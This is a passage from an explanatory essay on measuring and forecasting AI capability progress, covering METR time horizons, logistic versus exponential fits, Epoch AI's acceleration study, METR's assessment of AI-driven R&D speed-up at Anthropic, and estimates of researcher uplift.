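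Even here, someone has to decide which improvements count as equal. The contest had cut training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR prices each 1% cut in training time equally, so it treats saving 27 seconds at the start as equal to saving about 1.2 seconds near the end. This makes sense for efficiency research, where gains multiply, but measured in seconds, the same record would show progress slowing dramatically.

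Natural units don't make a trend safe to extend. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, but a commenter who agreed about revenue noted that extending its trend would have Anthropic earning as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years. Natural units do make the question definite. The date when labour saved rises fastest is a fact about labour, even if profits rise fastest on a different date. Someone planning for unemployment needs the labour date, while an investor may need the profit date.

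### Horizons measured against human reliability

Human performance can also replace the fixed 50% threshold. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on LessWrong, points out that people fail at long tasks too. A curve fitted to the results of METR's human testers puts their success rate at 22% on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on month-long ones. On such long tasks, a 50% threshold would therefore require an AI to succeed more often than the testers did. The post instead defines the horizon as the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than the human testers.

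On METR's fitted curves, the logarithm of the odds of success is a − b · log₂ t for an AI and a_h − b_h · log₂ t for the humans, where t is task length. The two horizons are then

50% horizon: log₂ t = a/b
human-relative horizon: log₂ t = (a − a_h)/(b − b_h)

The first becomes infinite only if b falls to zero, meaning that longer tasks are no harder for the AI. If the AI is already better than humans at short tasks, the second becomes infinite as soon as b falls to b_h, so it bends sharply upward as the AI's decline in performance with task length approaches the human one.

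Over the same period, the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months and the human-relative horizon every 1.9 months. In a statistical comparison that penalises extra parameters, a hyperbola received 99% of the weight for the human-relative horizon. For the 50% horizon it received 45%, slightly less than an exponential. According to the post, these weights depend heavily on which models the comparison includes.

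Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The human-relative horizon of the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 440 minutes. The difference came mainly from a small denominator, since b was 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for the humans, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both fitted curves predict almost certain failure at 444 billion minutes, so the figure is not a measure of useful work.

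The result also depends on human data that is weak because METR did not give its testers strong incentives to finish long tasks. If better-motivated people succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would shrink to 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4, reversing the order of the two models. The order can change because the human-relative horizon depends on how quickly each model's success declines as tasks get longer, as well as on its 50% horizon. The post's estimate of when AI overtakes people at every task length changes less, moving from September to December 2026 under the stronger baseline.

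### What survives a change of scale

The table lists four kinds of rescaling and shows which properties of a curve each one always preserves. The last converts steps between failures to reliability.

| Property | New unit and zero (aA + b) | Square (A²) | Logarithm (ln A) | Bounded scale (1 − 1/A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of systems | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dates and time lags | yes | yes | yes | yes |
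| Factor by which speed jumps at a sudden break | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Singular growth | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sign of acceleration, and the inflection point | yes | no | no | no |
| Whether the growth rate is rising | no | yes | no | no |

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) requires its qualitative conclusions to hold under the first kind of rescaling, and fixes one standard scale to remove the remaining ambiguity. This keeps the conclusions from depending on arbitrary units, like those of the ECI, but they can still change if the measure is replaced by its logarithm.

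Changing the measure also changes the feedback exponent. If A′ = kA^r and B = A^m, with m positive, then the exponent for B is 1 + (r − 1)/m. An exponent above 1 stays above 1, but an exponent below 1 can cross the lower threshold at zero. With r = 0.5, for example, A bends upward while its square root rises in a straight line. Taking the logarithm can also remove super-exponential growth. If A grows as e^(t²), its growth rate keeps rising, but its logarithm is t², which grows more slowly than an exponential.

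Singular growth is more robust to the choice of measure. Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. If one of them reaches infinity at a finite date, the other does so at the same date. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, but reliability and the number of steps between failures are not. Effective compute and general capability may not be similar either, because an AI with unlimited compute might still be poor at work whose quality cannot be checked automatically. This robustness is of limited use for tracking real systems, because measurements over a finite range cannot establish that growth is singular.

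Time lags are more practical. Vaintrob suggests using them to compare different types of model, because lags are measured in months whatever the units of the score. If a developer reached the leader's levels 12 months late in 2024 and six months late in 2026, it was catching up on every scale that ranks the systems in the same order. But we can't tell from the lag alone whether the leader was speeding up or slowing down.

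## Whether an inflection point can be recognised from data

Even with an agreed measure, it is hard to tell whether a curve has reached its inflection point. A logistic curve looks much like an exponential until it gets close to that point, and measurement errors can hide the difference.

### How little a ceiling affects the early curve

The growth rate of a logistic curve is k(1 − A/K), so at 5% of the ceiling it is only 5% below that of an exponential. The same is true of the level. Let E be the level the system would have reached if its earliest exponential growth had simply continued. The solution of the logistic equation then gives

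A/E = 1 − A/K

At 5% of the ceiling, the system is 5% below the exponential. It falls to half the exponential only at the inflection point.

The table compares an exponential with two logistic curves whose ceilings differ tenfold. All three start at 1 and double every year at first.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
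| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |

After four years, the two systems' levels differ by only 13%, even though one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. The levels differ by a factor of two in year 7, when the system with the lower ceiling has already passed its inflection point.

According to METR (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes a time horizon estimate uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. METR first estimated a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. After METR doubled the number of long tasks, the estimate rose to 320 minutes and the interval narrowed to between 170 and 729 minutes. A single estimate with that much error is compatible with both exponential growth and a logistic curve at its inflection point.

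Detecting a slowdown is harder still, because it means comparing speeds. Suppose three models are released a year apart, and each one's horizon is uncertain by one doubling either way. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two yearly gains is uncertain by √6, or about 2.4 doublings. Progress could slow from three doublings a year to one, and the data would not reliably show it. METR finds that the results of different models are correlated, which makes the comparison slightly more precise in practice.

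Having more models reduces random errors, but some errors affect only one end of the curve. Measurements of how long people take on long tasks are noisy, so the longest times are probably overestimates, which inflates the estimated horizons of the strongest models. METR roughly estimates that correcting this would shorten these horizons by about 30%, but cannot rule out anything from 0% to 60%. Such an error can make progress seem to accelerate at the end of the curve.

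The fitting method can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because the fitted success curve no longer had to account for failures on those tasks and became steeper.

### Studies of logistic fits

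*Trying to fit a logistic curve* (Cook, 2025) shows that fitting a curve to data from before the inflection point can fail completely or give very wide error ranges. A few points spread along the whole curve are more useful than many points at one end.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data, varying the precision of the points and the part of the curve they covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence.

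This rule does little to show whether AI is near a ceiling. METR's estimates have errors far larger than 10%, and nobody can check whether they cover half the range without already knowing the ceiling. The rule also assumes the curve is logistic. If it might be a Gompertz or Richards curve, the ceiling is much less certain.

Sandberg and colleagues, who constructed the curve whose growth is damped only from half its ceiling, report in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that S-curves often fit past data very well but predict poorly unless the data extend from before the inflection point to after it. An earlier post, *why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, explains that prediction depends on estimating how strongly growth is being damped, which early data may not show.

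Sandberg and colleagues also note that fits tend to place the inflection point near the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. A fitted inflection point close to the latest data is therefore weak evidence that growth is about to slow.

### A sigmoid fitted to the time horizon

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani, whose model of multiplying S-curves appeared earlier, used METR's data to argue that AI capabilities might soon level off. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models that were at the frontier when released, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fit puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025.

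METR's time horizons for models released around that date are close to 100 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

Their two-part model multiplies the capability of the base language model by a term for reasoning. With an S-curve for each part, the fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues compare the fits by mean squared error. They don't state the units, but the values are consistent with squared minutes, so the last column gives the square root as a typical error in minutes.

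| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two parts, each an S-curve | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two parts, each a flexible spline | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two parts, each an exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The single S-curve has the smallest error partly because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise that error. METR instead minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon.

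Fitting a curve by squared errors in minutes gives the latest models nearly all the weight. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. A curve that puts GPT-4 at twice its true value is off by 5.4 minutes, which adds 29 to the sum of squares. A curve that puts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only 10% too high is off by 17.3 minutes, which adds 299. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error would count about 50 times as much as the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max error.

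The single S-curve therefore depends mainly on the 2025 models, whose horizons rose almost in a straight line when measured in minutes. A logistic is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the fit placed the inflection point among these models. But an exponential also passes close to the same data. The table shows a straight line and an exponential that both pass through the first and last of these models.

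| Model | Published horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 (28–94) | 56 | 56 |
| o3 (April) | 94 (48–165) | 78 | 69 |
| Grok 4 (July) | 109 (48–235) | 115 | 99 |
| GPT-5 (August) | 138 (68–281) | 128 | 112 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November) | 173 (81–411) | 173 | 173 |

The straight line is slightly closer to most of the estimates. But it never differs from the exponential by more than about 16 minutes, and both stay well within every interval. The exponential doubles every 165 days, the same rate METR estimated for models released since 2023 on these tasks.

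Ge and colleagues also give a reason, independent of the fit, to expect a slowdown. They think base models improved exponentially as developers made them larger and trained them on more data, until the cost became prohibitive. Growth then came from training models to reason, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. New techniques tend to improve fastest when they are introduced, so the gains from reasoning may soon shrink as well.

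They acknowledge that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's exponential. They call the comparison of errors unfair because the methods minimise different things, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their stated aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. The conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a firmer title but the same aim.

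METR found that an exponential curve fits much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It considers a logistic curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign that growth is slowing, and warns that small changes in the early data could greatly change the ceiling such a curve predicts.

### What later models showed

METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. The estimated horizon was about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling implied by the single S-curve. Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that ceiling in December, but it was not among the 15 models. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

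Part of the increase comes from METR's new task suite, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the previous one. Raising the implied ceiling by 55% gives about five hours, still well below the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview. The single S-curve therefore levelled off much too early.

METR's older exponential trend also gave too low a forecast. If the horizon had kept doubling every 165 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it would have reached about four hours by February. METR estimates Opus 4.6's horizon at 7 hours 11 minutes even without the publicly available tasks, on which the model did unusually well.

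These results do not show whether the horizon doubled faster, more slowly or at the same rate once it passed 16 hours, because only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long and none was longer than 30 hours. According to The Decoder, METR said the suite could still show that a much more capable model was better, but could not support precise comparisons or extrapolation.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the tasks have run out only for the 50% success threshold. Progress can still be measured at 80%, where Opus 4.6's horizon was only about 70 minutes. But METR finds that reasonable alternative fits can double the 80% horizon for recent models. Progress at one threshold also may not show up at the other. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that when Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, its 80% horizon was 27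 minutes, about the same as for older models.

Testing the two-part model requires later data, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only after that. METR last added a model measured with the old tasks in May. Once reasoning passes its inflection point, the reasoning term can at most double. If base capability has already levelled off, as Ge and colleagues believe, the horizon can double only about once more after June 2026.

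METR published results on much longer tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the growth of some capabilities as still exponential. This is evidence against the two-part model's forecast, at least for tasks that a computer can check. AI models did less well when the work required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

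### Forecasts that levelled off too soon

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses the single S-curve as his main example of a common mistake. He agrees that every exponential eventually levels off, but he does not accept that this is likely to happen just when someone is analysing it.

His other examples are forecasts of solar power and birth rates. The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook repeatedly expected additions of solar power to level off, while deployment kept growing at about the same rate. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilise in countries where they then kept falling. (Alexander adds that South Korea's may finally have done so.)

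These cases show that experts can make the same mistake for years, but not how common the mistake is, because Alexander chose cases where the forecasts were wrong. A fair test would also count correct forecasts of levelling off, and trends such as the airspeed record, where anyone who expected growth to continue was wrong.

Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process behind a trend. When that is impossible, he recommends what he calls Lindy's Law, the assumption that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. His example is a visitor reading a sign that shows when a geyser last erupted. Another eruption within the hour is likely if the last was 10 minutes ago, but very unlikely if it was 100,000 years ago, because the visitor would have to have arrived at the very end of a very long cycle.

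The mathematics assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment in its life. Let x be its age and y the time it has left. The share of its life that has passed, x/(x + y), is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that the trend ends within the next y years is therefore

y/(x + y)

Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. Under the rule, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%, and the chance that it ends within seven is 50%. There is also a 50% chance that it ends between 2.3 and 21 years from now, with the rest split evenly between earlier and later dates, so the rule gives only a rough estimate even if its premises are right.

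The result depends heavily on when the trend is taken to have started. METR's data suggest that the time horizon began to double faster in 2024. If a new trend started then, it is only two years old, and under the rule it has a 50% chance of ending within another two. The rule also does not specify how the trend will change, so steady exponential growth could give way to faster growth.

People do not examine trends at random moments, either. A visitor's arrival does not depend on the geyser, but far more people ask about the future of AI now than in 2019 because AI has become more capable. If the number of people asking doubles every year until a trend ends, about half of all the questions come in the final year. A typical questioner would then be much nearer the end of the trend than the rule suggests.

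The rule also depends on treating time as the random quantity. We could equally assume that the current level is a random fraction of its ceiling. The median estimate of the ceiling would then be twice the current level, which would put a logistic at its inflection point about now, whereas applying the rule to time gives seven more years of growth. Applying it to doublings gives a third answer, a median forecast of about 15 more, because the horizon doubled almost 15 times between GPT-2's 2 seconds and 16 hours.

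Alexander's objection to the S-curve, which does not depend on this rule, is that anyone who predicts that AI will level off should explain what will stop it, using estimates of data-centre growth and algorithmic progress. The demand is reasonable, but it applies equally to anyone who predicts that the trend will continue.

### Trajectories that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, compares several possible futures. METR first estimates each AI model's time horizon and then fits a trend to the estimates. The reanalysis does both at once, and allows tasks that take people equally long to differ in difficulty for AI. In its statistical model, ability corresponds roughly to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a linear rise in ability means exponential growth in the horizon.

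The post fits four curves to ability over time. The curves predict held-out data about equally well, but their forecasts differ. The table gives the average dates at which each curve reaches 50% horizons of one month and 125 years.

| Shape of ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
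| Quadratic (super-exponential horizon) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating (S-curve) | almost never | almost never |

We therefore cannot tell from the data whether the horizon will reach a month in about two years or level off before then. Within the power-law family, the results point to super-exponential growth and against anything slower than exponential. But the saturating curve, which must eventually slow down, fits about as well, so even the apparent direction of the bend depends on which family of curves the analyst chooses.

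The post also fits a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date hardly differed from the analyst's initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

METR staff replied that the older data, from 2019 onward, would fit some of these shapes badly. When the post's author added those data, the shapes still fitted about equally well, although none captured a visible kink in the trend. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the post's intervals show, because the analysis treats the human times for each task as exact.

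Some bends in the time horizon may also come from the measure itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

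If ability improved steadily, the horizon would rise quickly through the easy range and then slow down, producing an inflection point on the logarithmic scale even though ability had not slowed. In Lee's rounded figures, the growth of the leading models' horizon accelerated instead. The horizon doubled about every six months as it rose from 4 to 40 minutes, and about every three and a half months as it rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

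### Knowing the mechanism and the inputs

Since the data fit such different futures, a forecast has to rely on information from outside the curve. In the earlier example of an infection that starts with one person, a town of 1,000 people would have 32 cases after a week, and a town of 10,000 would have 33. Nobody could realistically count cases well enough to detect that one-case difference, but anyone who knows the town's population knows the ceiling from the first day. By day 14, the smaller town has 523 cases and has passed its inflection point, while the larger one has 988 and new infections are still speeding up.

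Nobody knows where the ceiling on AI capability is, but the limits on some inputs are easier to estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast written in early 2026, attributes some of the fast progress since 2024 to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning. Developers could expand it quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but they can't keep doing so once it uses a large share. The post therefore predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

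Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 5% of a developer's computing power, and the amount it uses grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. Reinforcement learning's share is 12.5% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three. After about three and a quarter years it would need all of the developer's computing power, and from then on it could grow no faster than the total. The developer could predict this limit years ahead, even if the time horizon was still growing exponentially.

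A limit on one input does not determine when capability growth slows. Developers may find another source of progress and, according to the post, AI systems could begin to speed up research enough to offset the slowdown. The post's estimate also depends on how much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which is uncertain.

The failed forecasts of solar power and birth rates came from organisations with deep knowledge of those fields. Knowing a mechanism helps only if the forecaster can identify what will slow growth and measure how close it is. For AI, this means tracking spending on computing power, the share that goes to each kind of training, the returns to research and the length of each round of improvement. A forecast based on these quantities can be proved wrong long before capability levels off. For example, if reinforcement learning came to use most of the available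 computing power and the time horizon kept doubling just as fast, the explanation in *METR Time Horizons* would be wrong.

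## Whether AI progress is accelerating in 2026, and whether AI is the cause

When people say that AI progress is accelerating, they may mean that it is faster than it used to be, that it is still getting faster, or that AI's own work is speeding it up. Any of these can be true without the others. If the pace doubled in 2024 and has been steady since, progress is faster than before but no longer accelerating. If companies expand their computing power more quickly each year, progress can keep speeding up without help from AI. AI could do half of all AI research and progress could still slow down, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

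### Faster than before

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. On all four scales, a straight line means steady progress.

One of the eight curves was a straight line. Two allowed a sudden change. One of these used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and the other had a break at whatever date fitted best. The remaining five could bend upward throughout. The gentlest added a logarithmic term to a straight line, and the steepest was a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date.

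The researchers scored each curve by fitting it to the data up to a certain date and measuring how far off its predictions were over the next six months. Then they added another data point and repeated the process. This is a harder test than the one Ge and colleagues applied to their sigmoid fits.

Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The conclusion held whether the researchers used only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

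On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in recent training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect.

The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on other tasks. It also notes that within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power per answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Any of these changes could have caused the acceleration without AI contributing to the research.

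### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines a later speed-up at one company. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. The data included benchmark scores of unreleased models, staff numbers, and the computing power used for different kinds of training. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

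The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

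| Estimate | Speed since October 2025 (earlier speed = 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Same data, other ways of analysing it | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2 (1.3–3 would not surprise it) |

The lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean almost no change, so the result depends partly on how METR analyses the data. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

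The choice of scale also makes the 1.9 uncertain. A sudden jump in speed shows up as the same factor on any smooth scale, but METR compares average speeds over two long periods, in which Anthropic's models were at different capability levels. If a point on the index represents less real progress at today's levels than at earlier ones, part of the 1.9 comes from the scale. METR is also more uncertain about tasks that are less well specified than those in the benchmarks.

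### One step up, or speed that is still rising

Comparing two periods can show that progress is faster than before, but not that it is still accelerating. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the latest year. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

| What happened in the latest year | Gain after 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | Gain in the following year |
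|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 9 points in the fifth month, otherwise the old speed | 2.5 | 14 | 16.5 | 19 | 10 |
| Speed stepped up to 19 and stayed there | 4.8 | 9.5 | 14.3 | 19 | 19 |
| Speed climbed steadily from 10 to 28 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 12.6 | 19 | 37 |

Two straight lines with different slopes describe the step in speed exactly. They also stay within 2.3 points of the scores that a steadily climbing speed would produce throughout the year, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's ECI score. Because straight lines cannot bend, a two-line fit puts all the acceleration at the break, so the fit is not evidence that acceleration has stopped. If each pattern continues, the forecasts for the following year differ almost fourfold.

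The same problem affects Epoch AI's study. Two straight lines predicted best across the three accelerating measures, but on any single measure, several curves that keep bending upward also did well. Epoch AI therefore does not give a precise rate.

A single jump is easier to rule out once enough later models exist. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that its scores might be high because the model was unusually large, in which case progress could slow again once computing power returned to its trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic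 finished training three of these models between July and October. Three models in about four months make a return to the old pace less likely, but they are too few to show whether progress is still accelerating or has settled at a faster pace.

Epoch AI found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and METR found another speedup in October 2025. Two separate speedups in little more than a year would be some evidence that progress is continuing to accelerate in steps. But the two findings may partly reflect the same speedup. METR's earlier period begins in March 2024, before reasoning models, so its average mixes slower and faster progress. If Anthropic was already improving faster than this average just before October 2025, its rate of improvement has less than doubled since.

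A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of leading AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose towards Anthropic's as its share of the total increased. The best score among all developers can accelerate in a similar way when a company that has always improved faster overtakes the leader.

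### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR reaches its conclusion about AI partly by elimination. It had thought a large speed-up was unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and much of AI progress depends on computing power. Doubling the pace would therefore probably require some other input to grow much faster than before.

METR is confident that the computing power used for training was not growing faster. That rules out the most obvious alternative explanation for the speedup, including the idea that Anthropic began scaling up its models more quickly. Computing power may still have contributed a lot to progress. If training computation keeps tripling every year, it keeps adding to capability, but that steady growth cannot explain why capability is now rising faster.

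Other factors could still explain part of the change. Anthropic may have hired more researchers, run more experiments, collected better data or found a productive new training method. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, it guesses that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. METR thinks this share has grown over time. AI could therefore be sustaining the acceleration now even if it did not start it.

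Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. The public therefore cannot check the step from "training computation did not cause this" to "AI caused most of it". Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted version.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR calls these polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same factor. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and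 the wording of the questions.

A controlled experiment would be better evidence. METR ran one in early 2025 that randomly assigned software tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) found it difficult to repeat the experiment with newer tools because many developers refused to work without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so the results would understate its benefits. METR thinks developers gain more from AI now than in early 2025, but considers its new data very weak evidence of how much more.

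METR also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This forecast does not address what caused the speed-up. METR is not confident in the forecast, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detailed information.

Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Even with full access, METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine the evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's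 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that publishing the causes would help other companies go faster, and says many of METR's conclusions match his own.

METR says it may be overestimating the acceleration if it has given too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check, or to reasons why Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow. It says it may be underestimating the acceleration if some growth rates have recently risen further, if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again, or if AI's practical effects have grown faster than the index.

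Whether AI is the cause matters in practice for Anthropic, because its safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon reach this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

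### Estimating researchers' productivity from their code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's original time-horizon study, estimated how much AI raises a researcher's total useful output, which he calls researcher uplift. He based the estimate on the amount of code Anthropic's staff were merging, which was eight times as much per person per day as in 2021–2024. He presents the estimate as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

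Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI does not help with the other half of their work. In the simplest economic model, uplift is

U = M^b

where M is the increase in code output and b is the share of time that coding used to take. With M = 8 and b = 0.5, U is √8, or about 2.8.

This model assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree. Kwa also tried other values for the elasticity of substitution, ε.

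| ε | Coding speed per hour (before AI = 1) | Share of time spent coding now | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because coding time and coding speed must combine to give an eightfold increase in code. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the hours, they must write it about 23 times as fast. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding and need a smaller speed-up. The uplift is this stable partly by coincidence, since the effect of ε nearly cancels when M is close to e², or about 7.4.

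The quality of the code matters more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the source of the eightfold figure, says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code. In METR's early experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task with AI as without it. If Anthropic's AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, output has grown 4.4-fold rather than eightfold. After also adjusting for AI helping less with important code than with routine code, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful, or coding more than they should because they enjoy it.

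Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. He thinks it could be higher because AI also helps with work other than coding. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reports its author's impression that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the speed-up lower, nearer to 1.5 than to 4.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling the speed of researchers would not double the speed of AI progress, because experiments and training runs also need computing power. Cotra calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the speed of AI progress.

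Capability depends on software and training computation. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and training computation keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

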